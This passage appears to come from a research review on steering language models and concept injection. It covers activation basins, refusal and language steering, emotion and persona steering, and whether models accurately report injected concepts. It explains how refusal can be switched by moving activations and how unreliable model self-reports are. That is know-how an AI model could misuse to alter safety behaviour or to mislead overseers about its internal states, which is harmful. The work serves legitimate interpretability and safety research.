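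The study also complicates the claim that Gemma has no plateaus. Its main model, Gemma-2-9B, shows a clear plateau when pushed towards "wealth" or "gender". Janiak's group mixed pairs of prompts along a straight line and didn't specify which Gemma model they tested, so a difference in method or model could explain the disagreement.

### From plateaus to categorical perception

A flat stretch, a jump and another flat stretch resemble categorical perception, but "very" and "in" aren't two degrees of the same quality. Listeners who hear a series from "b" to "d" judge sounds that vary in one respect, and the experimenter can find the boundary in a separate task. No one could say in advance where the boundary between "was very" and "was in" should be, so the researcher can find it only by looking for the jump.

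When a model is given a mixture of two unrelated words, its later layers can strongly favour one of them. In a technique called soft thinking, a model reasons with weighted averages of token vectors instead of single tokens. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, gave a model mixtures of 60% one token and 40% another with a different meaning. They decoded each layer's activation into words and compared these with the words decoded for each token alone. Both tokens' words became more prominent in the first two or three layers. After that, the majority token's words dominated and the other token's words faded.

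*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) also found that ordinary models process such mixtures almost exactly like the leading token. Its evidence is weaker because the model itself set the proportions and rarely mixed tokens much. For the larger of the two models tested, the average mixture was about as uneven as 95% of one token and 5% of another. Even a perfectly linear network would give nearly the same result for such a mixture as for the leading token alone.

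The vector halfway between the activations for "very" and "in" may be one that no text produces. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) found weaker plateaus around artificial activations built from sparse-autoencoder features than around real ones, even when the artificial activations copied how features relate to one another in real ones. So the output may change quickly in the middle of a mixture because the activations there are unlike those the model normally produces, not because two categories meet there.

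Wurgaft and colleagues studied a network that predicts the next frame of a video of a car in a valley. The network's activations for the car's position lie on a curve. When the researchers moved an activation in a straight line between two positions, the predicted frames showed a blurred car, which then appeared abruptly at its destination. When they followed the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. Position is continuous and the network represents it that way, so the jump came from moving the activation in a straight line instead of along the curve.

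In Llama 3.1 8B, straight routes between weekdays, months, letters or ages also took the output further from anything the model normally produces than natural routes did, by a factor of 2.8 on average. Sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any of the days or ages. But a natural route doesn't guarantee that the output changes smoothly, at least for values that are separate words to begin with. Gupta and colleagues saw steps even when they followed the weekday circle at layer 2.

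The stretching is hard to dismiss as just a side effect of mixing vectors. Finlayson and colleagues found that later layers stretch the space between two real activations but not between two artificial ones with similar statistics, although the midpoint is artificial in both cases. However, they chose the real activations at random from web text. If almost any two of them have a barrier between them, the regions may be so numerous that they have little to do with categories like "dangerous" or "warm", each of which has to cover many different texts.

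### The same test along one concept

None of these experiments tracks graded versions of one concept through the later layers. Cacioli used graded numbers and compared the distances between them at each layer, but did not move an activation in small steps to see how that affected the following layers.

Steering comes closer, because a steering vector changes the strength of a single concept. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say statements typical of a particular personality, such as a narcissistic one. They varied the number of examples in the prompt and the strength of a steering vector. A formula in which steering adds to the log-odds of the personality in proportion to the vector's strength predicted the model's answers with a correlation of 0.98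 on held-out data. The answers could still switch suddenly, along the S-shaped curve that a linear code gives even without plateaus.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive a similar S-shaped curve for a concept's probability from a simplified model of a transformer, and their tests on eleven language models broadly support the theory. Neither study measured the step sizes between activations in later layers, so neither rules out plateaus there.

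A direct test could use the sentence "The bathwater is at N degrees, which feels", with whole numbers from 20 to 44. The first step would be to find the temperature at which the model's prediction switches from "cold" to "warm". The next would be to measure the distance between the model's representations of neighbouring temperatures, once at the number in an early layer and once at "feels" in a late layer. Dividing the late distance by the early one shows how much the layers in between have stretched each step. If the model represents temperature as categories, the ratio should be largest at the switch and small on either side.

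Every activation in this test comes from real text, so none is an unnatural midpoint. If she wants finer steps, she can mix the activations for 31 and 32 degrees, which are probably so similar that their midpoint is close to one that real text would produce. Mixing each pair of neighboring temperatures also follows any curve in the encoding much more closely than mixing 20 and 44 directly.

Writing the temperatures in Fahrenheit would control for spelling, because the tens digit changes at different temperatures on the two scales. It changes at 30 and 40 degrees Celsius, but at 80, 90 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit, which are about 27, 32 and 38 degrees Celsius. A stretch caused by the digits should move to the temperatures where the Fahrenheit digits change, while one caused by warmth should stay at the same temperature.

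The second variation changes the ending to "The bathwater is at N degrees according to the", so the next word is likely to be "thermometer" at any temperature. If the late layers still stretch the same step, they separate cold water from warm even when the next word doesn't depend on it. If the stretch disappears, the abrupt change comes from choosing between "cold" and "warm" as the next word, much as the jump between "very" and "in" seems to reflect what can follow them.

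## Steering between regions for refusal and for languages

If later layers compress some regions of activation space and stretch the zones between them, a steering vector should have little effect until it moves an activation across one of those zones. Finlayson and colleagues tested this with two concepts, refusal and the language of a text.

### A circle through an activation

Adding larger and larger vectors to an activation is a poor way to look for such regions, because this makes the activation longer as well as changing its direction. Models rescale their activations, so a very large added vector outweighs the original activation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach a limit that doesn't depend on the prompt. The effect of steering therefore levels off at high strengths whether or not the space contains any regions.

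Finlayson's group avoided this by moving activations around a circle centred on the origin, which keeps their length constant:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \|x\|\,(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, $u$ is a direction at right angles to it, and $\theta$ is the angle of the move. A few layers, $f$, map the circle to an output curve $\eta(\theta) = f(\gamma(\theta))$. The speed of this curve, $\|d\eta/d\theta\|$, measures how much those layers stretch the space at each angle. A basin is a range of angles with low speed, and a barrier is a peak in speed between two basins.

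Suppose two activations are 60 degrees apart, and the speed is 1 unit of output distance per degree for the first 25 degrees, 4 for the next 10 and 1 for the last 25. The middle 10 degrees are a sixth of the route but account for 40 of the 90 units.

The group compared real activations from web text with two kinds of artificial ones. One kind matched the mean and covariance of the real activations, and the other shuffled each coordinate's values across them. When the circle passed through two real activations, the speed usually peaked between them, whereas two artificial activations usually shared a single basin. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.996 in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

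The paper calls these basins "attracting", which is harder to establish. Low speed means the layers stretch a region less than its surroundings, but the layers need not draw everything in the region towards one point. The best evidence for attraction comes from the lengths of the vectors. Layers moderately lengthen real activations but often shorten artificial ones, and after enough layers the artificial ones start to grow at the normal rate. The artificial activations seem to have moved into the part of the space that real text occupies, though not necessarily into any particular basin. *There are walls in language models*, a forum post about Gemma 3 27B, also reports clusters, for types of response such as factual lists and stories, but concludes that they are not dynamical attractors.

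### From answering to refusing

A barrier between two random passages isn't tied to any concept, so Finlayson's group looked for basins tied to refusal. They used the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct as $u$ and mapped the stretching around every token of the model's answers. When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", each activation lay in a basin, and many had a second, shallower basin on the refusal side. When it refused a harmful request, the activations lay in the basin on the refusal side.

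The researchers then asked about the sky again and pushed the activation of the answer's first token to the slowest point of the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and its later activations fell in the refusal basin without any further push. Changing one token's activation was enough, although researchers more often apply a weaker push at every token of the request and the response.

The behaviour of the later tokens is weaker evidence for a basin than it looks. Each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so an answer that opens like a refusal will probably continue as one. The later activations would then look like those of any other refusal, whether or not a basin attracts them.

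The demonstration also uses a single harmless question, and ordinary steering can make models refuse harmless questions without using basins. The basin account also predicts where the switch from answering to refusing should happen. A push that stops just short of the barrier should leave the answer intact, and a slightly larger one should produce a refusal. Finding that difference would be much stronger evidence for the account than one push to the middle of the basin.

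Even then, the categories would be refusing and complying, not dangerous and safe, since a model can represent harmfulness along a separate direction.

### Three basins for three languages

Languages with different scripts are easier to test, because a single output token usually shows which language the model is writing. Finlayson's group averaged the activations at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B separately over Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and Greek. The differences between these averages gave steering vectors from English to Chinese and to Greek.

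Using both directions turns the circle into a sphere, and the stretching can be drawn as a map. The maps for six documents, two in each language, all show three basins, and each activation lies in the basin of its own language. The English basin is by far the largest, and the Chinese and Greek basins cover the rest of the sphere. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model organises languages hierarchically and gives English a privileged place. It could also reflect the larger share of English in the training data.

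They then moved activations from English towards Chinese and recorded the script of the most likely next token at each angle. The model produced English in the first basin and Chinese in the second. Some jump was inevitable, since the most likely token has to switch script somewhere, but the switch came at the barrier, which the group measured in the activations after layer 19, well before the softmax.

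English and Chinese are already separate categories, though, and very little text lies halfway between them. A barrier between the two languages is more like the steps between weekdays than a boundary between "warm" and "hot".

### Choosing the strength for each token

If steering works by moving activations between basins, it should fail when the push falls short of the target basin or overshoots it. Finlayson's group therefore chose a separate strength for each token, so that the activation landed at the slowest point in the direction of Chinese. If there was a second basin only in the opposite direction, which often meant that the output was already Chinese, they didn't steer. Less than 0.5% of the time, there was no second basin in either direction, and they used a fixed strength.

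They compared this rule with the plain difference between the language averages and with a fixed strength they tuned on 1,000 tokens of English Wikipedia. As an upper limit, they also picked the best strength for each token after looking at the outputs. They tested on 10,000 new tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web text. The figures are the shares of most likely next tokens in each script, excluding punctuation and other tokens that belong to no language.

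| Strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web text | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Tuned fixed strength | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Bottom of the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The basin rule beats the tuned strength by 1.0 percentage point on Wikipedia, closing 9% of the gap to the upper limit, and by 3.1 points on web text, closing 41%. The paper suggests the larger gain on web text shows that the rule generalises better. But the tuned strength also did better on web text than on Wikipedia, so it had not failed on unfamiliar text.

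The comparison with the plain difference is more impressive, and it is good evidence that the basins line up with the model's choice of language. The basin rule doesn't use any information about which language the model produces at a given strength, yet it does slightly better than a strength the researchers tuned using that information. If the slow points were unrelated to language, steering to them should not have worked so well.

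The small margin over the tuned strength is much weaker evidence that the basins cause that choice. Any rule that adapts to each token has an advantage over one fixed number, and this rule also leaves many tokens that are already Chinese unchanged. Taimeskhanov's group predict from a model without basins that the best strength varies with the context. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) also describes an adaptive method without basins. It weakens the push when an activation already points towards the desired behaviour, and reduces it or switches it off for prompts unlike the examples behind the steering vector. A comparison with a rule like that would show whether the basins themselves help. On Wikipedia, the basin rule also falls 10 points short of the upper limit, so the bottom of the basin is not the best target for many tokens.

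### Other reasons why steering is uneven

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the assumption that concepts are straight directions but drop the assumption that unrelated concepts are at right angles. They define each prompt's axis as the vector from the model's ordinary answer to an answer that expresses the concept. A steering vector averaged over many prompts will never match one prompt's axis exactly, so it also pushes the activation sideways. The target concept appears early if this sideways push leans towards it, and late or not at all if the push leans towards competing concepts. The hypothesis is named after the cylinder formed by the axis and the sensitive and insensitive sectors around it.

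They also prove that one cannot tell from the axis which sectors are sensitive, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same vector. In two dimensions, for example, the vector (1, 1) could be one unit each of a concept pointing right and a concept pointing up, or 1.41 units of a single diagonal concept.

They tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. When they kept a larger sideways part, the concept appeared at lower strengths, and the text also became incoherent at lower strengths. They also found that prompts with similar axes didn't need similar strengths (the correlation was −0.034). They take this as support for the unpredictable sectors, but a correlation near zero fits almost any account in which the threshold varies for reasons the axis doesn't capture, such as basins with edges at different distances. The formula they fit to the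 data is also odd, since it predicts no effect from a push exactly along the axis, which the theory treats as the ideal push.

The two accounts could both be true, since they explain different things. The cylinder explains why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another, and basins explain why the effect on a single prompt might come suddenly.

A third possibility is that the steering vector itself causes part of the problem. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) identifies a few "sharp" directions, in which tiny changes cause large and erratic changes in behaviour. They make up 1–5% of a typical steering vector's squared length. Removing them barely changed the vector's direction, but it reduced the curvature of the vector's effect about fourfold in the median case and improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested. Steering along the sharp directions alone reversed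 the intended behaviour 53–100% of the time. A jump that disappears without these directions would be poor evidence for a boundary between categories.

Sometimes a vector has little effect because it barely points towards the words that express the concept. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) steered two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters towards mathematical concepts such as "ring" and "group". In texts about a narrower concept, adding the vector for a broader one worked only at strengths between 0.15 and 0.55 times the typical length of an activation in the larger model, and between 0.36 and 0.55 times in the smaller one. At higher strengths the text became incoherent.

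Even inside this window, steering hardly changed the text. In the smaller model, the name of the broader concept appeared at most 0.73 times per 100 words, up from 0.51, and steering did not introduce any concept when the prompt was about an unrelated subject. The cosine between a concept's vector and the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name was typically 0.01 to 0.02, compared with an average of 0.06 to 0.09 for emotions. At a cosine of 0.02, the concept vector has to be 50 times as strong as that direction to have the same effect on the name.

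Gangloff counted an effect only if it moved his measure of the concept by at least 0.1 standard deviations. Even a perfectly steady response would therefore seem to start abruptly once it passed that threshold, so the lower edge of his window might look like the edge of a basin even if there is no basin.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the same idea to predict how well steering will work. The method applies the model's output matrix to the activations of an earlier layer and measures how often the right answer already ranks first. Across 24 pairs of categories in five models, this score correlated with how well steering could work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. For continents, the score was about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by up to 77 percentage points. For whether a number is odd or even, the score was below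 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than one percentage point.

Billa's forecast works for single-token answers but covers less of what happens in the middle layers. For factual concepts in Gemma-2-2B, his score was zero at the middle layer and steering there had no effect, but in other models refusal and language both respond to steering at middle layers. The score predicts how large an effect will be, as Gangloff's cosines do, but not whether the effect will build up gradually or arrive all at once.

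### Which concepts respond smoothly?

The best data on gradual effects come from human ratings. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions at eight strengths. They used 19 prompts, and ten people rated every text from each prompt on scales from 0 to 7. The table gives the average rating of the target emotion. Its last column shows how comprehensible people found the texts steered towards disgust.

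| Strength | Sadness | Joy | Anger | Fear | Disgust | Clarity of disgust texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 2.57 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 5.83 |
| 0.05 | 1.34 | 3.46 | 1.11 | 1.35 | 0.78 | 5.86 |
| 0.10 | 1.96 | 3.57 | 1.97 | 2.29 | 1.32 | 5.87 |
| 0.15 | 2.30 | 3.81 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 1.98 | 5.70 |
| 0.20 | 2.92 | 4.11 | 2.34 | 2.53 | 3.21 | 4.97 |
| 0.25 | 3.23 | 4.28 | 2.95 | 4.03 | 4.54 | 4.66 |
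| 0.30 | 3.68 | 4.63 | 3.36 | 4.50 | 4.60 | 3.47 |
| 0.35 | 3.54 | 3.83 | 3.10 | 4.80 | 4.86 | 2.77 |

Sadness rose fairly steadily until the last step. Disgust followed an S-shaped curve, with 62% of its total rise between strengths 0.15 and 0.25. The curve's flat top is hard to interpret because the texts were also becoming incomprehensible. Surprise, the sixth emotion, hardly responded. An automatic classifier's scores for disgust and fear rose more steeply than people's ratings and came close to the maximum, so the choice of judge can also make a response look more categorical.

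Studies of personality also mostly report gradual effects. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a steady, nearly linear relationship between steering strength and three traits, after excluding settings that made the model's text much less predictable. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that answers stayed coherent only up to a strength of 0.4 in either direction. Limits like these can make a relationship look linear when it would bend at higher strengths. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) sorts traits into natural, steerable and intractable mainly by comparing no steering with the maximum strength, so it provides little evidence about intermediate strengths.

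The same trait can also respond differently to steering in different models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found steeper curves for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in Qwen than in Gemma. But steering strengths are not directly comparable across models, so the steeper curve may only mean that a unit of strength is a larger intervention in Qwen.

Even within one model, the curve relating steering strength to effect can shift with the setting. Pinto's *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) compared models in ordinary chat with the same models working as tool-using agents. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering to induce a behaviour reached half its full effect at a strength of 33.0 in chat but 20.6 in the agent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding strengths were 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent. A fixed strength can therefore work in one setting and seem to fail in the other, even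 if both curves are smooth. Pinto fitted logistic curves, but other S-shaped curves fitted better in four of five cases, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

Some behaviours do change abruptly. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested steering on five traits of a model that acts as an agent. Autonomy and deference grew steadily with steering strength until the output suddenly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate strengths, then settled into a new, stable behaviour at high ones. This pattern best fits a move between basins, although the study didn't measure any stretching between layers. For persistence and risk handling, steering only suppressed the model's usual behaviour of asking the user, without producing a new behaviour.

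Emotion steering can also unintentionally make a model produce words in another language. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), the effect of steering generally grew with its strength, but starting at a strength of 0.03, Qwen2.5 models produced Chinese words that matched the emotion. Steering may have moved some activations out of the English basin. Mapping the stretching along the emotion's direction could test this.

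On this evidence, refusal and language switch abruptly, while emotions and personality traits mostly change gradually. But the evidence for refusal and language comes from individual activations and all-or-none outputs, while the evidence for emotions comes from averages, which can hide jumps. Suppose each of Diallo's 19 prompts jumped from a disgust rating of 0.75 to one of 4.86, at a steering strength that varied by prompt. The average of 3.21 at a strength of 0.20 would then mean that about 11 of the 19 had switched, and the curve would look just as smooth.

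The existing ratings could show whether disgust appears abruptly or gradually in each text. The average of ten raters was quite reliable (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so each text's average is informative. The change is abrupt if most texts at a strength of 0.20 score close to 0.75 or 4.86, and gradual if most score near 3.

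## Whether models can report how strongly a concept is active

Diallo's raters judged how much disgust a steered text expressed. A researcher can also ask the model how strongly the concept is active, and check its answer against the vector she added.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026) ran this test at Anthropic and called it concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To build a vector for "bread", he took the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model read the question and answered it, he multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at one layer.

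An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Without the first condition, a model that had just written "bread" several times could infer the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, detected and named an injected concept in about 20% of trials when the injection was made at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never reported one. Much stronger models have come out since, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to what current models can do.

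### Detection as an identification curve

Plotting how often a model detects an injected concept against the strength of the injection gives an identification curve, with "injected" and "not injected" as the two labels. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides two points on such a curve for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model reported an injection on 10.8% of trials at strength 2 and on about 39% at strength 4, and never reported one when nothing was injected. On a logistic curve through those two points, strength would have to increase by more than five units for detection to rise from 10% to 90%, so the average detection rate shows no sharp threshold.

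Detection could still jump at a different strength for each concept, since an average across concepts can hide jumps, as with the disgust ratings. At strength 4, the model detected "trees" 97% of the time but never detected "monuments". Settling this requires plotting detection against strength separately for each concept, with many trials at each strength.

The curve also moves when researchers change how readily the model says "yes". When Macar's group removed the direction for refusal from Gemma's activations, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Permanently adding a trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, without any false alarms. Neither change made the injected concepts stronger, so the detection threshold comes at least partly from how the model reports concepts rather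 than how it encodes them.

High injection strengths cause a different problem, because the model stops making sense. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They calculated detection rates from coherent answers only, and included strengths at which, for some layers, as few as 5% of answers were coherent. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are garbled and 8 of the other 10 report an injection. The detection rate is then 80%, although the model reported the injection in only 8 of 100 answers. Detection rates at high strengths are therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding coherence rates.

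### A bias towards "yes"

An injection can also make a model more inclined to say "yes" to anything. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026, first released in December 2025), Hahami, Sinha and colleagues injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence, and asked whether it detected an injected thought there. To adjust for the bias towards "yes", they measured how far the logit gap between "yes" and "no" moved from its usual value. For injections at layer 0, detection accuracy by this measure was 59.5% at strength 1, 94.1% at strength 2 and 97.3% at strength 5, which looks like a threshold between 1 and 2.

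Then they made the same injections and asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At strength 5, the gap moved 3.19 logits towards "yes" for the question about injection and 3.22 for the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. So the apparent threshold has nothing to do with detecting thoughts. (The model didn't usually say "yes" either. Its gap started at −3.96, so on average it still favoured "no" at strength 5.)

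The injection causes this bias, so trials without an injection can't reveal it. The control has to keep the injection and change the question. Lindsey ran that control on Claude and found no increase in "yes" answers.

The large open models gave more mixed results. Lederman and Mahowald found little bias on plain factual questions, but more when they worded absurd questions like the real question about injected thoughts. With injections at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either of these at this layer. At many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

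A prompt can make a model much better at detecting an injected vector, not just more likely to say "yes" in general. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a vector only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first turn of a conversation, and removed it before asking about it. When they just asked, the average probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When the prompt included a document on how models could access their earlier states, with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the figures were 39.9% and 0.8%. The increase from 0.2% to 0.8% is about 1.4 logits. The same increase with an injection would have raised the probability from 0.3% to only about 1.2%.

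Bias may still explain part of the 39.9%. Injection shifted answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. The document also had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, lowering its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a single injection strength, so their results can't show whether detection begins suddenly as strength increases.

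### Which injection is stronger?

A question that can't be answered "yes" avoids the bias toward that answer. Hahami's group showed Llama 3.1 8B two sentences, injected the same concept into both at different strengths, and asked which sentence had the stronger injected thought. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so that any preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. Psychologists call this a discrimination task.

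For injections at layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time with strengths of 3 and 7, and 73% with 2 and 6, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse with 3 and 5. From layer 15 onwards, average accuracy was 47%. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to degrees of strength, because the task was easier when the strengths differed more.

An all-or-none detector could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model registers each injection only as present or absent, picks the sentence where it registers one, and guesses when the two sentences seem alike. Its accuracy is then

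$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_{\text{strong}} - p_{\text{weak}}}{2}$$

where the two probabilities are the chances of registering each injection. Now let the threshold vary from trial to trial, anywhere between 2 and 8 with equal likelihood. The model registers a strength of 3 a sixth of the time, 5 half the time and 7 five-sixths of the time. It therefore scores 67% on 3 against 5 and 83% on 3 against 7, without any sense of degree. This is the labelling prediction again, with "present" and "absent" as the labels.

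The study also provides little evidence about how the size of the difference affects accuracy. Three of its four pairs (2 and 6, 3 and 7, 4 and 8) differ by 4, so the claim about larger differences rests on comparing them with a single pair that differs by 2. Those three pairs are more useful as the start of a discrimination curve, since they move the same difference up the scale. Accuracy should peak where the detection curve is steepest if the model uses a threshold, but fall as both strengths rise if it follows Weber's law. The score was higher for 3 and 7 than for 2 and 6, which goes against Weber's law, but two points are too few to show the shape of the curve.

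The decline in later layers may also occur because the injections become weaker relative to the model's own activations. Every injected vector had length 1 before the researchers multiplied it by the strength, whereas a model's activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer. A strength of 7 could therefore be a large disturbance at layer 3 but a negligible one at layer 25. Scaling each injection to the length of the activation it changes would remove this problem.

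### Ratings on a scale

The most direct way to learn how strongly a concept is active in a model is to ask the model for a number. Martorell and Bianchi (*Don't Ask*, 2026) asked eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9, at every turn of 100 conversations. They averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, and compared the result with the output of a probe for the same state.

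Steering along the probe's direction from low to high moved the average rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the concept, so these directions do affect the ratings the models give. But the ratings were poor measurements. Where the rating and the probe were clearly related, the probe's reading before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in the rating, compared with 13.6% for its reading just after. Asking the question moved the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last response, which had nothing to do with feelings, moved it just as far.

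The ratings were also often not specific to their concepts. The rating followed its own concept's probe more closely than it followed any of the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating followed the probe for interest far more closely than the one for happiness. Martorell and Bianchi steered at only three levels (low, none and high), which is too few to show whether the ratings rise evenly or jump.

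### What training changes

Researchers can train a model to report injected concepts. Macar and colleagues describe work by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning produced detection rates of up to 95.5% on new concepts, with 71.2% named correctly and no false alarms. In an early example from *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model correctly reported an injected thought about a volcano, a concept absent from its training.

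Training a model to detect an injection doesn't necessarily teach it to estimate the injection's strength. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained small Llama models to identify which of ten sentences had received an injection. Average accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6% for the 1-billion-parameter model, from 14.4% to 34.7% for the 3-billion model, and from 16.8% to 28.3% for the 8-billion model.

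They then gave the models the strength comparison, which none of them had trained on. In the smallest model, average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which the paper presents as a skill that carried over from training. If guessing scores 50%, as the paper states, the trained model did barely better than guessing. The 30.2% is also hard to explain, because a model that always picked the same sentence would score 50%. Either the untrained model tended to choose the weaker injection, or a pair counted only if the model got both orders right. In the second case, guessing would score 25%, and 52.2% would be a real gain.

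Training raised the model's accuracy on its best combination of layer and strengths from 49.9% to 100%. But the strengths in each pair (1 and 5, 2 and 10, 10 and 50) differ by a factor of five, so the results can't show how small a difference the model can report. In the two larger models, average accuracy on the comparison hardly changed.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual without registering what it is. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers at its best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Its wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept, but they weren't.

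A second experiment separated detecting an injected concept from naming it. Normally the model replies "Ok" to the explanation of the test. The researchers replaced this reply with the name of the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread". Naming improved more than detection at every layer in both models. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by 17.7 percentage points, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 points.

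Pearson-Vogel's results seem to suggest the opposite. When they prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to pick the injected concept from a list of nine, its late layers favoured the right answer 99.9% of the time for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept makes it a more likely answer simply because the vector pushes the model towards it. A model could therefore choose "death" from a list without detecting the injection.

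If models detect only that something is unusual, they may not be detecting injections. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any direct edit to its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish prompting from injection.

A model that reports only anomalies in its own state could still be called introspective, but its reports would not reliably show how strongly a concept is active, because a concept can be strongly active without being unusual. For example, the concept of danger should be very active in a model that is reading about an avalanche. Since this is normal, the model would report nothing.

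Disturbing a model's activations doesn't always make it report a change. Claude reported none of Lindsey's random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported only 9 in 100. But in Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), disturbance seems to matter more than the specific change. Ferrara mostly zeroed, rescaled or replaced parts of the activations of eight open models, instead of injecting concepts, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Seven of the eight answered "yes" more often after a push in a random direction than after the intended intervention. For Phi-4, the rates were 58.0% and 29.5%.

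None of the eight models could reliably tell an intervention from a trial without one. In the largest batch of trials, the AUC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Yet linear probes on the same activations were right 95.8% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral 7B. Cacioli similarly found models that could not name a digit boundary that was present in their representational geometry. Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.86 on untouched trials and 0.62 after an intervention. Its graded confidence therefore contained some information about the intervention that its yes-or-no answers did not.

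### Do the circuits act like thresholds?

To trace how Gemma 3 27B arrives at its answer, Macar and colleagues broke down the output of its MLP blocks into features and found two kinds that matter. "Gate" features push the model towards "no" and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carriers", in the layers just after the injection, respond more strongly to stronger injections and suppress the gates. Each of the hundreds of thousands of carriers responds to its own set of directions.

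When the researchers reset the main gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed gate values into runs without an injection made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. So the gates help determine whether the model reports an injection.

This resembles a threshold because the model outputs "no" by default and outputs anything else only when there is enough evidence. But the activity of the most important gate declines gradually as the injection gets stronger, rather than switching off at a particular strength. The decline looks much the same whether the researchers add the concept's vector or subtract it, so the gate responds to how far the activation is from normal. Any abruptness in the answer has to arise later, for example when the softmax turns a logit gap into "yes" or "no".

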